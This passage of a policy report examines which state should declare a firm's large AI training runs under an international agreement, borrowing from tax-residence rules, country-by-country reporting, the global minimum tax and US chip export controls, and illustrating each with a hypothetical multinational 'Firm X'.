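The table shows which state would report Firm X's run if an AI agreement copied each rule. The last column covers the harder case from earlier, in which everything except the parent moves to D.

| Rule copied | Firm X as it is | Everything except the parent in D |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants: the host state declares each site above the limit | None, since C's share is too small | None |
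| Nuclear research: a state declares what it funds, authorises or controls anywhere | B, if it licensed the run; otherwise B has only a weak duty to report research on its territory | A, if its government backed the run; otherwise none |
| Space objects: the connected states choose one | A, B or C, most sensibly B | A, if ordering the run through a subsidiary counts as procuring it |
| Seabed mining: sponsorship by the states of nationality and effective control | B, and also A on the economic reading | A on the economic reading; otherwise none |
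| Airlines: a ranked list of tests | B | None, since the list leads to D |

As Firm X is now, every rule except the chemical one can lead to B, which would declare the whole run. The airline list leads to B with the least argument. It fails when the subsidiary moves to D because it was written for a field in which nearly every state with an airline belongs to the organisation, so there was little need to cover cases where the rule picks a non-member.

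An AI agreement will probably have many more non-members, at least at first, so its list of tests would need another to cover them. If the earlier tests led to a state outside the agreement, the duty could pass to the state of the ultimate parent, which for Firm X is A. Putting the parent's state last would ordinarily keep A from interfering with B and avoid a dispute between them over who regulates the subsidiary. A would still depend on the parent company for the figures.

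## Tax rules that decide where a multinational group files its report

International tax rules start with the ultimate parent, which CORSIA's ordered tests for airlines never consider. A large group files one report on its worldwide business with the tax authority in its parent's state, and that authority passes the report to other states where the group operates. If it doesn't, those states can demand the report from the group's local companies. A similar rule for training runs would assign a state to answer for the runs in most versions of Firm X. The main difficulty is that tax reports arrive a year or more after the events they describe, while an AI agreement needs notice before a run starts.

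### Where a company is resident for tax

A company normally pays tax on its profits in the state where it is resident. Some states, including the United States, treat a company as resident if it is incorporated there. Others look at where its managers make the main decisions, which tax treaties call the place of effective management. Many states use both tests. China, for example, treats a company as resident if it is either incorporated or effectively managed there. If an AI agreement used the effective management test and ByteDance's managers made their main decisions in Beijing, the group's Cayman Islands parent would count as Chinese, regardless of who held financial control.

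A company that is incorporated in one state and managed in another can be resident in both. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, addresses this in Article 4 of its model tax treaty, *Articles of the Model Convention with respect to Taxes on Income* (2017). Under that article, the two tax authorities try to agree on one state, considering where the company is effectively managed, where it is incorporated and any other relevant factors. If they can't agree, the company loses the treaty's tax relief except where the authorities allow it.

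Before 2017 the model treaty assigned a company claimed by two states to the one where it was effectively managed. That rule would suit training runs better than negotiation, since a run could end before two governments agreed. The newer penalty is still worth copying. A developer claimed by two states could be required to file with both until the states settled the matter, which would give it a reason to help them reach agreement.

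### When computers count as a place of business

A state can also tax a foreign company that has a permanent establishment there. The OECD model defines this as a fixed place of business through which the company carries on its business, such as a branch, office or factory. A subsidiary is not automatically its parent's permanent establishment, even if the parent manages the subsidiary's business. The relevant question for an AI agreement is whether a state that hosts only a firm's computers can treat the firm as present there.

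The OECD's commentary on its model treaty discusses this for online shops. A website has no location of its own, but the server that stores it does, and the server can be a permanent establishment. According to the commentary, which a paper by the United Nations (2020) reproduces, this depends on four conditions:

- The company has the server at its disposal, for example because it owns or leases the machine and operates it. Paying someone else to host a website isn't normally enough, even if the customer chose the location.
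- The server stays in one place long enough to count as fixed. It doesn't matter that someone could move it.
- The company carries on at least part of its business through the server. Nobody has to work there if the equipment runs automatically.
- The server does more than preparatory or auxiliary work. Displaying a catalogue is auxiliary for an online shop, but concluding sales, taking payments and delivering products are not.

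Training models is surely part of an AI developer's core business, so Firm X would meet the last condition easily. The result would mostly depend on its contracts. If the subsidiary in B leased and operated a dedicated cluster in C, it would probably have a permanent establishment there. If it bought the same computing from a cloud provider, it probably wouldn't. The law firm Loyens & Loeff makes this distinction for American AI companies in Europe and considers exclusive, identifiable server space much riskier for them than a shared cloud. Bowler Smith and Le (2026), in *Data Localization as Tax Nexus*, reach a similar view of five South-East Asian countries where data laws can push foreign AI providers into controlling local servers. (They discuss servers that run finished models, not training.)

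The requirement that the server be fixed could also cause trouble. Countries have rarely found a permanent establishment at a place that a business kept for less than six months, and a campus the size of the one in Johor could finish Firm X's run in nine days.

The Danish Tax Board has ruled that a foreign company could manage software in a Danish data centre without having a permanent establishment (a taxable presence) in Denmark. *Danish Tax Board rules Danish data center does not create a permanent establishment* (2020), by the accounting firm EY, describes the case. A group's regional headquarters, outside Denmark, was the only customer of a Danish data centre that another company in the group owned and operated. The headquarters' software team could install and remove programs remotely. The board found no permanent establishment because the Danish company ran the servers and the headquarters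 didn't control them as an owner or operator would. It had ruled the same way on similar arrangements in 2015 and 2016.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, takes an even narrower view. Under its manual page *INTM264700*, a server can't be a permanent establishment of a business that sells through a website on it, whether the business owns or rents the server. The United Nations tax committee also recognises that companies could word their contracts to avoid a permanent establishment, and it leaves such cases to rules against tax avoidance.

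Negotiators should therefore be wary of making a declaration depend on a permanent establishment. Firm X could change whether it has one in C without moving any chips, by signing a different kind of rental contract.

The OECD has a more useful test for staff who work from home in another country. EY's *OECD 2025 Update* (2025) describes a benchmark of 50% of working time and a test of whether the company has a commercial reason for the person to be there. An AI agreement that considered where researchers work could use a similar figure, so that a few engineers working abroad for a month wouldn't involve another state in the declaration.

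### How Apple's Irish companies came to be resident nowhere

Two states can each have a sensible test of tax residence and still leave a company resident in neither. In 2013 a US Senate inquiry examined three Apple subsidiaries that received much of the group's income from outside the United States. The BBC's *Apple tax and the Irish connection* explains that the companies were incorporated in Ireland, but Ireland treated companies as resident only if their managers ran them from there. The United States generally based residence on where a company was incorporated. Apple could therefore claim that the companies were not tax resident in either country.

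The same could happen to Firm X's subsidiary. Suppose B is responsible only for companies managed in B, A is responsible only for companies incorporated in A, and the parent's directors manage the subsidiary from A. Neither state would have to declare the run, even though both laws are ordinary. An agreement can prevent this by setting one test for all parties or by naming a default state.

Ireland's 2013 amendment added a default rule for companies that were incorporated there but managed in a treaty partner's territory. Ireland treated such a company as resident if the difference between the incorporation and management tests would otherwise have left it with no tax residence (Irish Statute Book, *Amendment of section 23A of Principal Act (company residence)*). OECD's *Ireland Tax Residency* describes a broader reform in 2014, which made incorporation in Ireland the usual test. Existing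 companies had a transition period until 31 December 2020, according to Irish Revenue's *Revenue eBrief No. 020/21* (2021).

A separate dispute concerned how much tax two of the companies, Apple Sales International and Apple Operations Europe, owed on their Irish branches' profits. Irish tax rulings from 1991 and 2007 had accepted the companies' own methods of calculating those profits. In 2016 the European Commission decided that the rulings were unlawful state aid worth about €13 billion. It objected that Ireland had left out profits from intellectual property licences, essentially because the companies' head offices were outside Ireland. A lower EU court annulled the decision in 2020, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-465/20 P* (2024) restored it and settled the case.

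The judges accepted that the right comparison was between the work of the Irish branches and that of the same companies' head offices, leaving aside the work of Apple's American parent. The Commission had found that these head offices had no staff or premises. The judges did not need to find that the companies were resident in Ireland. *Your Homework Will Be Graded* (Anderson, Baeten and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ireland then said it would finalise the recovery of about €14.1 billion, including interest, from an escrow account.

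An agreement on training runs could adopt this reasoning. If a company is officially based in a state where it has only an empty office, the state where its staff work could declare its training runs instead.

Ireland had gone to court to avoid collecting the money because it wanted to defend its tax rulings and stay attractive to foreign companies. It gave way only because the Commission could take it to a court with binding authority. A state trying to attract AI laboratories might be just as reluctant to question them. An AI agreement may have no body like the Commission to compel it, which is a good reason to let more than one state demand a declaration.

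### One report for the whole group

Country-by-country reporting came out of a project that the OECD and the G20 countries set up to limit tax avoidance. A group's report shows its revenue, profits, tax, staff and assets in each country, and lists its companies and their main activities. OECD describes it as a tool for assessing risk, which means that it helps tax authorities decide which groups to examine more closely. The procedure has five steps:

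1. **The group checks the threshold.** It must report if its combined revenue was at least €750 million in the previous financial year. Accounting Today's *Enhanced Global Tax Disclosure in the Post-BEPS World* gives 2016 as the first year of reporting.
2. **The ultimate parent files the report in the state where it is tax resident.** It has 12 months from the end of the financial year, as EY (2015) explains. Each of the group's other companies tells its own tax authority which company will file and where.
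3. **The parent's tax authority sends the report to other states where the group operates.** This normally requires a tax treaty or convention that allows the exchange, and a further agreement between the two authorities to carry it out.
4. **The group can appoint a substitute.** If the parent's state doesn't require the report or can't share it, another company in the group can file in a state that does both.
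5. **A host state can demand the report from a local company.** It may do so if the parent has no duty to file, if the necessary agreement between the authorities is missing, or if the parent's state persistently fails to send reports.

The threshold applies to the whole group, so a company cannot avoid it by dividing its sales among subsidiaries. A group consists of the companies whose results the parent must combine in one set of accounts, or would have to combine if its shares were traded on a stock exchange. The definition therefore includes private companies. Accountants already apply this test every year, so using it would spare negotiators most of the argument about "effective control" in the seabed rules.

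Revenue would be the wrong threshold for AI, however. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, when its revenue was far below €750 million. An agreement could keep the accounting definition of a group but base the threshold on the total computation used in a training run.

The fifth step can leave the host state without a report, as a flow chart by the campaign group Tax Justice Network (2020) shows. If the parent's state requires a report but has no tax information treaty with the host, the host can't receive the report through exchange, and under the OECD's model law it can't demand a local filing either. A poorer country with few treaties can therefore be shut out even when the parent has filed correctly. An AI agreement should give every party the same right to see a declaration, without requiring a separate treaty between each pair of states.

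### How well country-by-country reporting works

On paper the coverage is very good. Governments review one another's rules every year, and by 2022 more than 100 countries and territories required the report. The reviewers concluded that almost every group above the threshold had to file somewhere. By then, more than 3,000 exchange relationships between pairs of tax authorities were active. The published statistics for 2018 drew on the reports of nearly 7,000 groups.

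These figures measure laws and paperwork, not whether the reports are accurate or how often tax officials act on them. In its *Review of BEPS Action 13* (2020), the OECD asked for comments on how tax authorities were using the reports and on whether the main table should list each company separately instead of giving totals by country. The second question would matter for training runs, because a country total could hide which subsidiary launched a run.

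Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, compared changes in groups' tax rates before and after the reporting rule began, and also compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. The groups that had to report ended up with effective tax rates about one to two percentage points higher. The evidence that they had stopped shifting profits between countries was much weaker.

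De Simone and Olbert (2022) used the same threshold in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* and found that groups that had to report simplified their structures and increased investment and employment in European countries with favourable tax rules. This suggests that some of them kept their tax advantages and moved enough real activity to justify them. An AI developer that had to report where its researchers worked might likewise move them to a state with looser rules, which would at least put the researchers and the report in the same state.

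Comparing groups just above and just below a threshold is most informative about groups near it, and the largest AI developers belong to groups far above it. The studies are still decent evidence that a confidential report to governments can change what firms do, but they can't show how a firm would react if it had to report before acting.

### The global minimum tax

A newer set of tax rules, the global minimum tax, reverses the default. It is meant to make groups with revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15% in every country where they earn profits. If a group pays less in a country, one or more states collect a top-up tax.

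Suppose Firm X's subsidiary in B earns €100 million and pays 9% tax. Ignoring a deduction for staff and equipment, that is €6 million short of the 15% minimum. B may collect the €6 million through a domestic top-up tax. If B doesn't, the parent's state A can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If A doesn't apply that rule either, the state of a holding company lower in the group can collect it. The undertaxed profits rule covers any amount still uncollected, and lets the other states where the group has companies each collect a share based on the group's staff and tangible assets there.

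The group also files an information return with the figures behind these calculations. Every company in the group must file in its own state unless the ultimate parent, or another company the group has chosen, files in a state that will share the return. The deadline is 15 months after the financial year ends, or 18 months for a group's first return. The earliest returns were due in June 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how well the filing works.

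The information return's default suits training runs better than the one in country-by-country reporting, where a host state has to establish that something has gone wrong before it can demand a report. With the information return, each local company remains responsible until somebody has filed properly, so nobody has to prove that the parent's state has "persistently" failed. That would be hard to prove for a firm that carries out one very large run a year.

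The minimum tax gives the host the first claim to the money, while the parent usually handles the return. This division also makes sense, because the host has a strong claim to tax profits earned on its territory and the parent has the worldwide figures. Similarly, A could receive Firm X's declaration while C kept the right to inspect the computers.

### The 2026 arrangement for American groups

The United States objected to other countries taxing American groups under these rules. In June 2025, after Congress had considered a retaliatory tax, the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent. On 5 January 2026 the OECD published the detailed arrangement, which it calls the side-by-side system. RSM, an accounting network, reports that 147 countries in the wider group negotiating the rules had agreed to it.

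Under this system, US-parented groups can choose to owe nothing under the income inclusion rule or the undertaxed profits rule. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the justification was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. The exemption covers financial years from 1 January 2026, and the United States was the only country that qualified when the OECD announced it. A separate exemption, which Mondaq describes, removes only the undertaxed profits rule for groups whose parent's state has a qualifying tax system, even if that system doesn't tax worldwide profits.

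The arrangement needed action by other governments. According to RegFollower, the European Commission confirmed on 12 January that the arrangement applied within the EU's minimum tax directive. EY (2026) advised American groups to watch whether each country with possible taxing rights put it into effect. The OECD has promised a review by 2029, and Skadden (2026) notes that this could lead to changes.

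The undertaxed profits rule was a back-up, and the United States, which had the most to lose from it, obtained an exemption before the rule had been in use for long. Most of the largest Western AI developers have American parent companies, so the United States could well ask for a similar exemption in an AI agreement, on the ground that its own reporting law was good enough.

Other parties would lose little by accepting American law as equivalent if the American government received full declarations and shared them. But under the tax deal, host states kept their domestic top-up taxes and gave up the right to tax American groups' profits in other countries. A similar deal on AI might let C ask only about computing in C. C would then see only its own share of Firm X's run, and the run as a whole could again go unnoticed.

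### A parent-first rule for training runs

An AI agreement could combine the group-wide threshold of country-by-country reporting with the default of the minimum tax return. The rule might work as follows:

1. A run needs a declaration if its total computing exceeds 2×10²⁶ FLOP, wherever the computers are and whichever companies in the group take part.
2. The ultimate parent files one declaration in its own state, with the computing, staff and companies involved in each country.
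3. That state sends the declaration to a common registry, and every party with a link to the run can see it.
4. If the parent's state is outside the agreement or has no reporting law, the group can name a subsidiary in a member state to file instead.
5. Until the registry confirms a valid declaration, every member state with part of the firm on its territory can demand the whole declaration from that part.

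In the Firm X example from the start of this report, the parent files in A. Its declaration shows the researchers in B and the computing in C and D. B can compare the declaration with the researchers' records, and C can compare its share of the computing with the data centre's records. The registry has one declaration, so it doesn't count the run three times. No party to the agreement can inspect the computers in D, but the parties know that the computers exist and how much work they are supposed to have done.

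If the parent were in D and everything else stayed where it was, A would no longer have any connection with the firm. D has no duty to collect a declaration, so the group should name its subsidiary in B as the substitute. If it doesn't, B can demand the declaration anyway. Filing through the subsidiary should work well, because it launched the run and already has most of the figures.

The case would be harder if the parent had launched the run and the subsidiary in B had only supplied some of the staff. European law on country-by-country reports partly addresses this problem by requiring a local subsidiary to ask its foreign parent for the missing information. If the parent refuses, the subsidiary files what it has and tells the tax authority about the refusal. An incomplete declaration of a training run would still be a useful warning if it recorded the parent's refusal.

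C may have no one to ask for a report. A host state makes its demand to a local company or a permanent establishment, and Firm X may have neither in C if it only rents cloud computing there. The operator of the data centre could report its own 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP but might know nothing about D. The agreement would have to let C act through the operator, for instance by forbidding the operator to sell very large amounts of computing to a customer who has neither supplied a registry number nor stated that the run is below the threshold.

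The table shows how the rule copes when different parts of the firm move to D:

| Where Firm X's parts are | Declaration by the parent | Back-up if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Parent in A, researchers in B, computers in C and D | Filed in A | B from the subsidiary; C if the firm is present there |
| Parent in D, researchers in B, computers in C and D | None required | B from the subsidiary; C if the firm is present there |
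| Parent in A, everything else in D | Filed in A | None |
| Parent and researchers in D, computers in C and D | None required | C, probably only through the operator |
| Everything in D | None required | None |

The airline list failed in the case shown in the third row. Parent-first filing handles that case without a special clause, though A would have to rely completely on the parent's figures. The fourth row shows the weakest arrangement the agreement could still cover, and it depends on the operator in C.

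Putting A first has a drawback in the ordinary case, because B is closer to the researchers and would probably understand the declaration better. B would also have to promise in the agreement not to block A's requests for the subsidiary's records.

### Why a run cannot wait for the annual accounts

A group prepares its country-by-country report from accounts for a year that has already ended. Suppose a developer started a training run on 1 January 2026 and reported it on the same timetable. The parent would have until 31 December 2027 to file, and its tax authority would normally have another three months to send the report to other states. Those states might not receive it until the end of March 2028, 27 months after the run began, and by then the developer might have replaced the model twice.

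Tax authorities can tolerate delays because they can collect the money later, with interest. Ireland's recovery of money from Apple, for example, concerned tax advantages that went back to 1991. A late declaration of a training run can lead to a fine, but governments can't regain the chance to ask questions before the model existed.

The back-up therefore has to take effect before the run starts. The agreement could require the parent to file 30 days before the start. If the registry had no valid declaration 14 days before the start, the local companies would then have to file, and operators in member states could not begin the work until someone had filed. These periods are illustrative, but the 14-day period has to be long enough for B or C to get an answer and short enough that developers don't have to settle every detail months ahead.

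Advance notice also relies on an estimate of the FLOP in a planned run, whereas tax reporting uses revenue for a past year, which an auditor can check. Developers may stop a run early, extend it or move it. A developer that planned 1.9×10²⁶ FLOP and then continued to 2.1×10²⁶ would have had no duty to declare at the start. The agreement could require notice somewhat below the threshold, an update before the run passes its declared total or moves to another country, and a final figure when it ends. Only the final figure could follow the tax model fairly closely, since by then the data centres would have records to check it against.

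## Export-control rules that classify a firm by its headquarters or owners

Export-control officials have to decide whether to allow a sale before the goods leave, so they classify buyers in advance instead of waiting for annual accounts. An AI agreement would need to do the same if declarations are due before a run starts. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, has three tests that could help. They depend on the nationality of the person receiving technology, on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and on how much of the company blacklisted firms own. The headquarters test is the most useful for choosing an answering state. But the bureau designed it to keep chips away from certain countries, and it gives two answers for Firm X.

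### The nationality of research staff

Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a laboratory needs a licence to send a chip design to China, it also needs one to show the design to a Chinese engineer in California. The rule goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule exempts US permanent residents. A parallel rule on "deemed reexports" covers laboratories abroad that share American technology with staff from a third country.

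Going by citizenship makes sense for secrets, because people take their knowledge with them when they go home. It would not work for assigning a training run to a state. If Firm X's team in B had citizens of twelve countries, twelve states would have an equal claim to declare the run, and the list would change whenever somebody joined the team or changed citizenship.

The rule also applies only to technology and code on a control list, which limits the AI work it covers. The Biden administration added an entry for model weights (a model's trained parameters) in January 2025. The bureau has since removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In 2023, the bureau was still inviting comments on how its chip controls should treat deemed exports, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced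 chips*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also given an employer's headquarters more weight than an employee's citizenship. American rules restrict the help that US citizens may give to advanced chip factories in China, even if they work for a foreign company. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) explains an exception for individual Americans whose employers are headquartered in allied countries. The bureau wanted to stop those employers from discriminating against American staff. An AI agreement that classified training runs by researchers' nationality could encourage similar discrimination in hiring.

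### The headquarters of a company or its ultimate parent

The headquarters test dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November that year. A seller needs a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in a listed country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company is located. The listed countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), which include China and Russia.

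An American seller needs a licence to send AI chips to the German subsidiary of a group based in Beijing, even though Germany isn't on the list. The subsidiary would be German under the rule in *Barcelona Traction*. The bureau can take the Beijing parent into account without disputing that, because its order is addressed to the seller and concerns the chips.

For a year, companies were unsure whether the test still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, and that May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) traces the confusion to this announcement. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the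 older license requirement had never lapsed.

Applying the test can take a lot of work. Hamamoto (2026), whose company sells export-compliance software, points out in *BIS Advanced Computing Guidance (May 31, 2026)* that shipping documents show where goods are going but rarely who controls the buyer. An Irish buyer may belong to a Cayman Islands company that belongs to a group in a listed country. The seller has to trace the ownership through company registers, ownership filings and direct questions.

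The bureau also uses the test to collect information. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires some applicants for chip licences to list remote users of the chips who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parents are headquartered there. This is the closest the headquarters test has come to being a reporting rule. The bureau learns which of a data centre's customers are from those places, but not what they are training.

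### Companies that blacklisted firms own

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 classifies a company by its owners instead of its headquarters. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a risk to its security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them. The rule extends these restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by firms on that list or on a similar list of military users.

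The holdings of different listed firms are added together. If one listed firm owns 30% of a data-centre company and another owns 25%, the total is 55%, so the data-centre company faces the same restrictions as its owners, even though neither controls it alone. If the second firm sold six percentage points to an unlisted investor, the total would fall to 49% and the automatic restriction would end. Anyone exporting to the company would still have to treat the listed firms' large minority holding as a warning sign.

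The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

The Affiliates Rule can add the two holdings together because the United States has listed both owners. A 50% test for which state declares a company's training runs could not combine holdings from different states. If the 30% owner were from state A and the 25% owner from state B, neither state would have half of the company, and the test would assign it to no state. The test would assign an equal joint venture between owners from A and B to both states.

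### What the rule of November 2026 controls

Until recently, these tests applied to chips a company bought but not to chips it rented. The bureau decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* explains.

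The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely ends this. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect on 19 November while the public could still comment on it. (The text calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, following an executive order.)

Its main provision concerns data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to one if it knows that the data centre will supply significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a listed country. Officials consider each application individually. The requirement doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show users.

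Several features of this provision would be useful in an AI agreement:

- **Linked sites count together.** Data centres that are networked to share work as one system have a single threshold, as Morrison Foerster explains. Splitting a job between them doesn't bring it below the limit.
- **The control continues after the sale.** If a data centre later starts serving a company from a listed country above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence at that point.
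- **Sellers and operators must investigate their customers.** They have to check for direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a listed country.
- **Existing arrangements are covered.** A data centre that was already providing significant computing to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it may face restrictions on future chip exports.

The other main provision concerns Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up with someone else. Advanced chips for these five countries now need a licence, except for companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States. For example, Microsoft could equip its own data centre in Johor without a licence, while DayOne, which has its headquarters in Singapore, would need one for its campus nearby.

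The exclusion depends on regular reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Stan says the duty to report falls on the American companies that benefit, but Morrison Foerster specifies that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file the reports. The difference matters for an AI agreement because a seller can report how many chips went to which site but may not know what the customer trains on them. In 2024, the bureau had proposed collecting information on training runs from the developers themselves.

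### "Significant", "headquartered" and "ultimate parent"

Under the rule, computing is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

That is very low compared with the threshold in Firm X's agreement. At the speed assumed earlier for the Johor campus, 760 H100s would take about 19 years to finish Firm X's run. In 90 days they could perform about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the amount that requires a declaration. The limit also applies to the capacity a customer can use, not the computation in a particular run, so a company that runs a popular chatbot could exceed it without training anything.

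The bureau has been less exact about the other two terms. Its May 2026 guidance uses both without defining either, as do the answers it published in 2023 with "headquartered". The word could mean a company's registered office, the place where its directors meet or where most of its senior managers work. These are usually in the same country for a bank or a carmaker, but that is less likely for a start-up that has moved to please its investors.

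A registered office would be the weakest way to identify a developer's headquarters, because some of the firms that rent out business addresses provide little more than a mailbox. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for Non-U.S. Corporate Service Providers* (2024) warns firms that rent out addresses to make sure their customers don't use them to evade export controls. An AI agreement could avoid the problem by using the tax test of effective management to identify the headquarters and the accounting definition of a group to identify the ultimate parent.

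### Objections to the rule

Some of the criticism concerns how the government wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Outside drafting doesn't make the rule wrong, but BIS has to interpret "headquartered" and may not know what the drafters meant by it.

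The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable", which is understandable because the bureau had treated remote access as outside its controls since 2009. The firm also advises companies to comment on the size of the threshold and on how linked sites are added up. A company with many sites may have to work out whether they form one system or several, and whether to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

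Affected governments have mostly objected to the economic cost. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, and analysts expect closer scrutiny of chips to slow that investment, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after the bureau released the text, Malaysia nevertheless told its data centres to comply. By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had qualified that position, accepting the rule for American firms but rejecting limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

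Singapore is studying the rule and wants "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Its government has also said that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). In saying this, the government accepts that a Singaporean address may not determine where a company belongs.

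These reactions are milder than those of European governments in the pipeline dispute, probably in part because of the rule's penalties. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls, and they have no comparable supplier to turn to.

### Chinese developers and computers in South-East Asia

According to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), one reason for the rule was that Chinese companies were using data centres in the region. Most of the evidence about which companies use them comes from journalists. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese groups training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres.

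The Wall Street Journal reported on one such arrangement in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, carrying 80 terabytes of training data in total. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to bring the results home. The company had previously rented computers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When checks on Singaporean customers became stricter, it set up a company in Malaysia with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as the parent.

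The customer on the contract thus changed from Singaporean to Malaysian, while the engineers, the data and the people in charge stayed Chinese. A rule based on incorporation would have moved the duty to declare from Singapore to Malaysia. A headquarters test would have assigned it to China both times, but only if someone traced the ownership through the offshore holding company, which would have been difficult for an outsider.

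Megaspeed is a less clear-cut case. It is a data-centre company headquartered in Singapore that was part of a Chinese gaming group until 2023. American officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips on to China, as Stan reports, while Megaspeed says it follows American law. In October it was building a large data centre in Kota Tinggi, Johor (pictured in Garekar (2026), *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). If its Singaporean headquarters is genuine, Megaspeed counts as Singaporean under the headquarters test, whatever its history. A test of the company's nationality cannot settle the officials' suspicion, which is about where the chips go.

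### How Manus changed its headquarters

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching a topic and building a website about it. Chinese entrepreneurs founded the company behind it and developed the product in China. In 2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed many of its staff in China. At the end of December, Meta announced it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

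The Chinese government still claimed authority over the company. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, which screens foreign investment, prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it.

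Under the American headquarters test, Manus would have been Chinese at the start of 2025, Singaporean by the end of that year, and American once Meta became its ultimate parent. The Chinese authorities gave more weight to where the technology and its makers came from. They could act wherever the company was based, because some of those people were still within their reach.

The company moved managers and staff to Singapore as well as changing its place of incorporation. An AI agreement should probably recognise such a move, or companies could never leave the state where they began. But it needs to set a date on which the change takes effect. A sensible rule would fix the answering state from when a developer gives notice of a run until it files the final figures. If the firm had moved its headquarters within the previous year, the old state could keep a right to question it.

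The case is limited evidence about large training runs. Manus was built mostly on other companies' models, so the firm would probably have had nothing to declare. The Chinese government also wanted to keep technology and talent at home, which is a stronger motive than wanting to receive a firm's reports. States might give up a duty to report training runs more readily than they would give up a promising company.

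### Refusing a sale and assigning a duty

A single link between a buyer and a listed country is enough to require an export licence, so export-control officials don't have to rank the buyer's links. An agreement on declarations needs a ranking because it has to choose one state from several that may all have a link to the developer.

If an agreement copied the headquarters test directly, two states could have to declare the same training run. The test covers a company if its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's is in a listed country. Firm X's subsidiary is headquartered in B and its parent in A, so both states would have to declare the run. The agreement could solve this by ranking the two headquarters, as the parent-first tax rule does, so that the subsidiary's counted only if the parent's was in a non-member state.

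The American tests are also too narrow for a reporting system, because they do not cover most of the world. A French developer that trained a model in Norway would have no link to a listed country, so the data-centre control would not apply to it. Export control is meant to work this way, but a reporting system with the same gap would miss a run just because the developer came from a friendly country.

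Mistakes also have different consequences. If an official wrongly treats a company as Chinese, the company may lose a sale or have to wait for a licence, but it can apply again. If an agreement assigns a run to the wrong state, that state may have no access to the records, and the right state may assume that the other is dealing with the run.

A Chinese firm that can't buy chips also has a stronger reason to hide its headquarters than a firm that only has to fill in a declaration. The exclusion for American companies gives them a reason to be open about their headquarters, since they get chips without a licence in return for reports. An AI agreement could similarly offer easier access to chips to developers that register with an answering state and declare their runs.

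### Firm X and the origin of its chips

The November rule also uses a connecting factor that wasn't among the six at the start of this report, the origin of the technology in a data centre's chips. The United States has authority over the data centres in Malaysia because their chips contain American technology, regardless of where the centres are, who owns them or who their customers are. If a state that exports chips joined the AI agreement, it could allow each large export only on the condition that the data centre reports the runs it hosts.

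For Firm X, the different tests would give these results:

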